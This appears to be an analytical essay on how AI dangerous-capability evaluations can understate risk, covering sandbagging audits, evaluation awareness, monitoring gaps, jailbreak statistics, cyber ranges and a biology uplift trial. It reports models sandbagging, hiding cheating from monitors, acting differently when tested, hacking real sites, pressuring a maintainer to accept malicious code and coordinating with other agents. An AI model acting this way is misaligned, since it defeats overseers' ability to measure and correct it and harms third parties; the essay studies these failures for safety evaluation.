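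In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If a doubling adds 5 percentage points, for example, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens adds about 17 points. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. The number of tokens needed is also a problem for testers, since each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

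Plotting progress against tokens helps a tester interpret a failure. If the curve is still rising when the tokens run out, the result mostly reflects the token budget. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, although a different set-up might still take it further. On the 32-step network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the ability to continue. Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview also levelled off, but only after completing a large share of the steps.

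Newer models usually make better use of a large token budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, while the later ones generally kept improving. A company that gives every new model the same small budget may therefore underestimate each one by more than the last. AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons on its cyber tasks, because without the limit recent models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple agent software make models look weaker than they are. This underestimate is acceptable for tracking a trend, but it makes the results unsuitable for a rule-out argument.

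### Feedback, tools and further training

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points when it didn't. Which figure is more relevant depends on the threat. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following laboratory advice may find out only after days. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks, so a person who can't recognise the right answer would benefit less than the main results suggest.

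Better tools can matter more than a larger budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, without retraining it, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. If a company had set its capability threshold at 50%, the first test would have placed the model far below it.

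Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't set an upper bound on what a model can do. For misuse, they require only that testers be better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help from the model. A company has an advantage over most attackers because it can test a version without refusal training and train the model further on the dangerous task. Even with this advantage, it may not outdo a government with expert staff, and it loses the advantage if someone steals the weights. For a model that acts on its own, beating human attackers is not enough, because the model might use abilities that no person managed to draw out.

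Further training is the strongest of these tools, but it can raise scores even when a model isn't hiding anything. In AISI's experiments on sandbagging, training on one correct solution sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too. This helped with elicitation but made it harder to identify the sandbagging models.

### Models built to hide an ability

To judge a method for finding hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models for this purpose. Researchers train such a model to do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to measure what the model can really do, and see how much of that ability a tester recovers without the password.

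*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a contest between two teams of three or four people at AISI and its partners. The red team built five models, two sandbaggers and three harmless ones. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. The harmless models had to keep nearly all of their original ability, but the red team could make them look suspicious by adding odd behaviors, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

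The blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. To win, it had to estimate the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every harmless model, with evidence that a referee found clear. It also had a weaker model, known to be harmless, for comparison.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, while coin flips would have got an average of 2.5 right. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, a detection rate of 50%, and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 100%.

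In an earlier practice game, the red team made little effort to hide anything, and reading answers and changing prompts mostly worked, although one sandbagger went undetected. In the final game, the sandbaggers imitated a weaker model well enough for their mistakes to look natural. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests. But they also reacted to the odd habits of harmless models, and the blue team struggled to tell which positive results to trust.

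In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct solutions written by Claude Opus 4.1. A single solution was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. This helped the blue team find the sandbagger it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A large improvement after training shows that the earlier test underestimated the model, but not whether the model was sandbagging or learned from the training how to answer that kind of question.

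A company deciding whether to release a model may need only the recovered score, since the ability is dangerous whatever kept it hidden. A company that wants to know whether it can trust its model also needs to know why the ability was hidden, and the experiment did not yield a reliable way to find out. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task before relying on the results.

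That advice can be hard to follow. Training on tasks where the models had not been sandbagging didn't restore the hidden abilities, and neither did training them not to refuse, so the tester needs correct solutions to the task being tested. Those exist for known security flaws, but as Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, no one can write training examples of an attack that no human has discovered. The experiment also used questions with clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to remove from open-ended work.

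Open refusals are easier to correct for. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used probes to detect refusals and counted each one as a success to get a cautious upper estimate of the model's performance. This correction doesn't help when a model appears to try but gives a wrong answer.

### What built models show about natural ones

If a method fails to catch a sandbagger that researchers built, it can't be relied on to catch every sandbagger. Success with such models is weaker evidence that the method works. Training restored the abilities of both sandbaggers in the final game, but two successes out of two are compatible with a method that fails up to 78% of the time, by the same calculation as for a test with no dangerous results. That bound applies only to sandbaggers made in a similar way, and the red team made both of its sandbaggers from the same model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

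Sandbagging that arises by accident could be easier or harder to detect than sandbagging that is trained in. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that sandbags to achieve its own goal might reveal this in its written reasoning. It might also resist attempts to draw out its abilities, which a password-locked model has no reason to do. Taylor and colleagues therefore warn that training to draw out hidden abilities may work better on their models than on natural sandbaggers.

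A 2026 experiment by Anthropic came somewhat closer to the natural case. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward, so that it would cheat to get a high score. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, the model also cheated in ways that it had not practised in training. When it learned that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or to override the monitor. In situations with no grader or reward, it mostly behaved well. An audit made up only of such situations would therefore have missed the problem.

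### Recognising a test and acting on it

In October 2025, the Fortune article *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. The article drew on Anthropic's technical report on the model. A year later, according to the news site Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two findings don't form a trend, because they concern different companies' models and probably different tests.

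A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. To find out whether recognition changes its behaviour, testers have to vary the clues that it is being tested and compare the results. Anthropic did this with its reward-seeking model, using coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. When the instructions presented the tasks as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often wrote that it was holding back because the test rewarded honesty. The same clue made no significant difference to how the model behaved before its reward training. The effect of awareness therefore depends on what the model is trying to achieve, and a figure such as 41.1% does not measure that effect.

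A weaker method is to compare the samples in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. The most artificial prompts may be the easiest to recognise as tests, and they may also be unusually easy or hard to answer. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

It matters which prompts a model recognises as tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises a random 41.1% of the prompts. If a test of 520 prompts finds no dangerous behaviour, only about 306 of them are informative, and the upper confidence bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour rises from 0.57% to about 1%, which is a modest loss. But if the model recognises exactly the prompts that would otherwise have triggered dangerous behaviour, the test provides no bound.

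Anthropic argues in its August *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests of how models behave. Mowshowitz objects that awareness would undermine the tests much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case they exist to detect. The objection has merit, because experiments on well-behaved models can show that awareness makes little difference to them, but a dangerous model might respond quite differently to the same clues that it is being tested, as the reward-seeking model did.

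OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The warning is relevant to the test in which OpenAI left security systems exposed as bait and Astra never attacked them. Astra may have had no inclination to attack, or may have recognised the bait.

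### Why more samples don't remove a shared cause

Adding prompts doesn't help when one cause, such as a missing tool or deliberate underperformance, makes them all fail together. Let q be the chance that, if the model is dangerous, a shared cause of this kind hides the danger throughout the test. Without such a cause, a model with a dangerous rate p still passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that a dangerous model produces a null result is:

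q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100 and q is 10%, a dangerous model has a 10.5% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts, compared with 0.5% if no shared cause were possible. With 5,200 prompts, the chance is still 10%. If the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe before testing, and a safe model always passes, even an endless series of clean results would leave a 9% probability that the model is dangerous.

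Reducing q has a much larger effect. If testers reduced it to 1%, a dangerous model would have only a 1.5% chance of passing the original 520 prompts. Nobody knows q, so testers have to argue for a value from experiments like AISI's. The formula still helps them decide what to work on first. In the example where q is 10%, about 95% of the dangerous models that pass 520 prompts do so because of the shared cause, so testers should look for that cause before writing more prompts.

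The best additional checks are those that would fail for different reasons. Reading a model's answers and changing its prompts both depend on the text the model produces, and both failed in the auditing game when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training and probes work differently and recovered some of what those methods missed.

### Anthropic's evidence on covert capabilities

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as heavily used inside the company. Much of the report's argument about misaligned models depends on the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, Anthropic's term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company relies on. If models lack this ability, clean results from tests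 and monitoring are good evidence that nothing is badly wrong.

According to Mowshowitz, the evidence comes from tests of four skills that a model could use to mislead its overseers:

- **Opaque reasoning.** The model works out a plan without writing down the steps.
- **Secret keeping.** The model writes out its reasoning but leaves out what it wants to hide.
- **Disguised action.** The model does something harmful that looks like ordinary work.
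- **Selective action.** The model misbehaves only on chosen occasions, so that most checks find nothing.

Anthropic found its models poor at all four. The company had already included tests of this kind in its system card for Mythos Preview, where it checked for coded messages in the model's reasoning and for the ability to deliberately take an action only very rarely or to hide a secret password. In August it also reported that Mythos 5 and Model 2, when asked to guess the main weaknesses of Anthropic's internal monitoring, did not name the ones the company considered most important.

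This is better evidence than the fact that no one has caught a model sandbagging. But a model with strong covert capabilities could fail these tests on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about how strong these capabilities are, and that many of its other claims would then no longer hold. This circularity would be more worrying if the capabilities appeared suddenly. If they improve gradually, some earlier model should do fairly well on the tests before any model is good enough to fake a low score. A large jump in capabilities between two tested models would weaken that argument.

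METR raised a related doubt in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the model could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. It considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Forkast reports that Astra's internal reasoning was harder to follow than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although monitoring based only on the models' actions worked better for Astra.

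Anthropic also relies on noticing misbehaviour when models work inside the company, and its record there is mixed. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large review of old records, which it began after the events at OpenAI. The episode shows that serious misbehaviour can go unnoticed even when a model doesn't try to hide it. It isn't evidence of covert capabilities, because the models had not necessarily hidden anything.

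Anthropic describes gaps in its own monitoring. One AI monitor reads the output of most internal users' sessions, and a second stage filters its alarms before people review about 50 cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic measured, it also discarded most of the real alarms. Anthropic admits that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the places that aren't monitored.

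In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from its models "very low", though higher than before. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low". Axios attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". Mowshowitz doubts the value of much of the evidence. He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true of current models but expects it to become less true over time.

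## Adaptive testing by experts and automated attackers

A tester who suspects that a model's scores understate its capabilities can use adaptive testing, choosing each step based on earlier results instead of drawing more prompts from the same list. If a model stops halfway through a task, a security expert can supply a missing tool, reword the goal or ask for the hard part separately. An automated attacker, usually another AI model or a search program, can make similar adjustments thousands of times.

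A combination lock with four dials of ten digits illustrates how much feedback can reduce the number of attempts needed. Someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If they hear a click when a dial reaches the right digit, they need at most 40 tries, because they can solve each dial separately. Testers get feedback closer to those clicks from a model that explains where it got stuck than from one that gives the same short refusal to everything.

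An adaptive search looks for the prompt that works best, while a fixed sample estimates how the model responds to an average prompt. The search therefore imitates a skilled attacker better, but it is harder to interpret when it finds nothing, because the rule of three assumes random draws and an expert's prompts are not random.

### When a failed search is informative

Kaur uses two rates to weigh the evidence from a failed search. The rate q₁ is the chance that the procedure gets a dangerous result from a dangerous model, and q₀ is the chance that it gets one from a model whose risk is acceptable. A failed search multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Kaur converts this ratio into bits, each of which halves the odds.

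Suppose a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds of danger fall to a ninth of what they were, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. If a dangerous model misbehaved on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model on 1 in 2,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without misbehavior to provide the same amount of evidence.

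Now suppose the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models. A failure then reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable only to two-thirds of their previous value. Five independent failures together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than a single failure by the first team.

The table shows the probability of danger after a search, for someone who considered danger and safety equally likely before it:

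| Success on dangerous models (q₁) | Success on acceptable models (q₀) | After one failure | After five failures | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.002% | 90% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 12% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 48% | 38% | 91% |

Kaur chose the rates in the first three rows for illustration, and they don't describe any real team. The last row adds a team facing a very hard target, which it rarely breaks, even with a capable model. A success by this team is therefore strong evidence that the model is capable, but a failure is almost no evidence that it isn't. Many expert tests of the most dangerous capabilities are probably closer to this row than to the first.

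Companies often report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Kaur argues that this is the wrong measure because it doesn't distinguish the first row from the third. An attack that works on every model doesn't show which models are safer, although a company might reasonably conclude that none of them is safe enough.

A success in a capability test may not show that the model has the capability. The expert may have supplied the key idea, or the model may have found a shortcut that the grader accepted. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Reading the records of successful runs is therefore as important as counting the successes.

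### Why a whole campaign is one trial

An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial, because if the first idea was wrong, the other 99 prompts may all have pursued it. Kaur thinks the most likely way for a tester to misuse the formula in their own favour is to count these prompts as separate trials.

If a hundred failed attempts within one campaign are wrongly counted as independent, they give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the success rate. Counted as one failed campaign, they give an upper bound of 95% on the rate at which such campaigns succeed. Five independent failed campaigns would lower that bound to 45%. An independent campaign starts from the beginning with a different operator or random seed, and shares nothing with earlier campaigns. Even then, five experts who learned the same methods in the same company may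 overlook the same thing.

Evidence from so few trials can be strong only if the tester knows that the procedure usually works on capable models, which requires a positive control. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build control models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the new model is sandbagging and the control isn't, the measured q₁ will be too high.

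The other rate, q₀, is harder to measure because the tester needs models that are known to be acceptable. Where nobody can estimate it, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which may understate how informative a failed search is. It is still unknown how well adaptive searches find very rare behaviour, and Kaur considers this the most important open question for the limits on what fixed tests can establish.

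### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

After only a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical.

At that point OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the threshold, but it paused some internal work, restricted the network access and tools available in tests, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. The company took these precautions because a rule-out argument had failed. Waiting for proof of danger would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under rules written for a weaker one.

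OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still called the evidence preliminary. That evidence and the Hugging Face break-in had made the company's work on monitoring, alignment and containment during training more urgent.

Expert-led tests then supplied stronger evidence. Besides the browser attack described earlier, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer, as OpenAI reported on 1 September. Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical.

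An outside evaluation found a similar jump but also a limit. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a firm that tests models for cyber risks, the released model did much better than Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
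| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row are compatible with OpenAI's rating because they cover only the hardest challenges in one set. Neither model solved any of these, so the comparison can't show how often a Critical model would. The difficulty labels are also a rough guide, since Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones. Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 shorter exercises at least once.

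### The UK institute's hardest network

AISI had been running out of tests that were hard enough. The Decoder reports that frontier models had been fully solving its basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026, and that in the spring GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's hardest class of individual tasks. AISI's early simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, imitated small company networks with no defences, and the model started with a foothold inside.

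In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish one of the ranges, "The Last Ones". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A null result on "Cooling Tower" therefore became outdated without the release of a new model.

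AISI then built Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security authority, reviewed the design. The network follows many practices that experts recommend to real companies. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not plant a weak path for the model to find.

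AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

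GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

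Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% lower bound of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, if the runs were independent. But all twelve runs were against the same network, so they show that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy and are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed against other well-defended networks.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news site article, lists three further caveats. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first doesn't weaken the evidence of capability, since a capability test is supposed to remove refusals. The other two matter more. Defenders who notice an intruder can shut it out and erase its progress, and 15 hours would give them time.

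AISI said the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are mainly relevant to the second of OpenAI's two conditions, that a model given only a general goal can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target. A test on a single simulated network can't establish the first condition, which concerns many real systems.

Sol's failures are more informative because the Astra models succeeded on the same range. When builders plant no route into a network, they can't be sure that one exists. Had AISI tested only Sol, its failures might have meant that the network was impossible to break into or that the test was faulty. The Astra models' successes ruled out both explanations, so those models served as positive controls. EconoTimes calls Sol the control model, and Sol did serve as a negative control, because OpenAI had already judged it to be below Critical. Sol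 failed where two models above that threshold succeeded, which suggests that the range separates the two groups well, though three models from one company are a small sample.

Zero Energy could now make null results cheap to obtain. If a new model had GPT-6.2 Astra's ability and succeeded in at least 78% of runs, it would have at most about a 1% chance of failing three independent runs in a row. At Astra's median cost, three runs would cost about $500. The calculation would not hold if the new model needed different tools or was sandbagging. Three failures also would not predict how the next model will perform, since Sol failed completely only one generation before Astra succeeded completely.

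### From dangerous capability to safeguards

After OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the case for release rested on its safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse), continued to search for misuse after the event, and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

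The evidence for these safeguards also comes from samples. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol. It based this claim on offline tests, attacks by people inside and outside the company, and regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. Regression tests are good at catching safeguards that have become weaker, but they provide little evidence about new jailbreaks, because the company has already had the chance to fix the old ones.

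On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the share of requests that got through fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI didn't give the number of requests in its announcement. If there were 200 independent requests, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 5% to 13% for Astra's true rate.

The improvement gives less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If refusals were the only safeguard and attempts were independent, an attacker with an 8.5% chance of success per attempt would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 99% chance in fifty. At Sol's rate of 41%, the chance would be 65% in two attempts.

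Assuming that attempts are independent can make this estimate too high. Suppose 10% of forbidden tasks are poorly protected and an attempt at one of them succeeds 85% of the time, while all attempts at the other 90% fail. The average success rate per attempt is again 8.5%, but an attacker with one randomly chosen task would have at most a 10% chance of success, however many times they tried. If a company reported success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts at the same task, readers could see which pattern is closer to the truth.

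The assumption can also make the estimate too low, because attackers learn. In February 2026 AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak works for many different forbidden requests, so an attacker has to find it only once. OpenAI also used automated attackers to look for universal jailbreaks when it tested GPT-5.6, and it widened its classifiers to cover the ones they found.

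A second layer helps most when it fails on different requests from the first. If a classifier independently caught 90% of the harmful answers that got past Astra's refusals, 0.85% of attempts would succeed, and a hundred attempts would still have a 57% chance of at least one success. If the same jailbreak defeated both layers, the classifier would provide no extra protection against it.

Safeguards can also limit the number of attempts. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. At a success rate of 0.85% per attempt, the attacker would have about an 8% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance would rise to 56%. Testing whether the company can recognise the same person behind several accounts might therefore be more useful than trying another thousand jailbreak prompts. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction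 by monitoring high-risk users across more than one conversation.

OpenAI also had to show that Astra would not cause harm on its own initiative. In addition to the bait test described earlier, it tested what the model did after an automatic reviewer blocked one of its actions. Astra never tried to get round the reviewer. Yet on 28 September AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* that the model carried out such attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be correct, because OpenAI tested for particular kinds of overreach and its clean results did not extend to the kind AISI examined.

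### Tests that reached real people

The more realistic a test is, the more harm the model can do during it. In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an old one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance.

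Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures are a poor basis for estimating how often either model would do such things elsewhere, because in a number of runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its remit. AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

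The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Kaur's requirement that repeated campaigns share nothing is therefore harder to meet on the open internet.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

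AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. Testers now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default, case by case. In August, OpenAI had also moved to isolated test environments and promised to recommend security controls to outside testers running high-risk evaluations.

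### What containment costs

Containment can make a capable model fail. A real attacker can look up documentation, download a new tool or read about a flaw that became public yesterday. If the test environment blocks these, the procedure will detect dangerous models less often, and a null result will be weaker evidence of safety.

The first team in Kaur's example succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If cutting off the internet lowered the first rate to 50% and left the second unchanged, a failed campaign would lower the probability of danger from 50% to 36%, instead of to 10%. The company would need about four failed campaigns to get as much evidence as one provided before.

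Testers can recover part of the loss by giving the agent a local copy of the tools and documents it is likely to need. They can't copy everything, so their selection reflects what they expect the model to try. As a positive control, they could run the agent on harmless tasks with and without the restrictions to see roughly how much the restrictions reduce its success. If the difference is large, the company should report it next to any null result.

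Other unrealistic test conditions have the opposite effect. A network without active defenders is easier to break into than a real one, so a model's success there overstates the danger. AISI said in May that it planned to add active defences to its ranges, which would make a success more convincing. But a company hoping to rule out a capability would learn more from a failure on the undefended version, because that version is easier.

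## Trials with human participants and decisions about biological risk

The model carried out the attack itself in the cyber tests. In most biological weapons scenarios, a person must still do the laboratory work, so the danger depends largely on how much a model's advice helps that person.

### Why quiz scores don't measure help

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post about running a large laboratory trial. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models had overtaken experts on most published multiple-choice tests of this kind and were quickly nearing perfect scores.

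These scores show what a model knows when an expert has written the question. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention, may not notice that an answer is wrong, and may be unable to carry out correct instructions. The scores also don't account for what the beginner could have found without the model. If a model answers 90% of someone's questions correctly, and they could have answered 85% with an hour of searching, the model has mostly saved them time.

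In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday results. More realistic questions help a little, but the new tasks still test the model alone.

A randomised trial directly measures the help a model adds by comparing volunteers who have the model and the internet with volunteers who have only the internet. Their harmless task must require some of the same skills as the dangerous one, and the graders should not know which group each sample came from. The researchers should also count participants who quit as failures, because a model that drove the weakest ones to quit would otherwise look helpful.

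*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns about two problems that are less common in drug trials. Volunteers may lack the strong motivation of an attacker, so the standard recommends payments that give them a similar drive to succeed. Members of the internet-only group may also use a chatbot at home, which would make the model look less helpful than it is.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

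*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked.

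The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was added for the last two weeks. The other 76 people could use the internet but not AI. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before being randomly assigned to a group.

The main outcome was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the skills needed to rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence.

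| Outcome | Model group | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (P = 0.025). That is weak evidence by itself, because Hong and colleagues made many comparisons and one could easily reach that level by chance. But the model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

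### How much help the trial rules out

On the main outcome, two more successes would have put the model group ahead. A standard calculation shows how uncertain this makes the result. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, and the standard error of its natural logarithm is

√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers and got 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, that the models tripled the success rate on these tasks, but not that they doubled it.

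Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on the number of successes. A trial with thousands of participants but still only nine successes would have had almost the same interval. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than they had expected.

The trial had only an estimated 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would therefore miss such an effect 64% of the time, and would find no significant effect about 95% of the time if the models made no difference. The likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no effect is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 40% probability after a non-significant result.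 For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability falls from 50% to about 22%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group. Researchers can learn more at lower cost by measuring progress at many points. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on another laboratory study, argues that researchers should collect several measures of success along the way instead of testing whether "uplift occurred as a single binary inference". It also recommends recording how participants use the model.

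After seeing their main result, Hong and colleagues did something similar, combining all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, in one statistical model. The model estimated that AI access raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). That is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it describes average participants, and a company also has to worry about the few people who are unusually good at laboratory work or at using chatbots.

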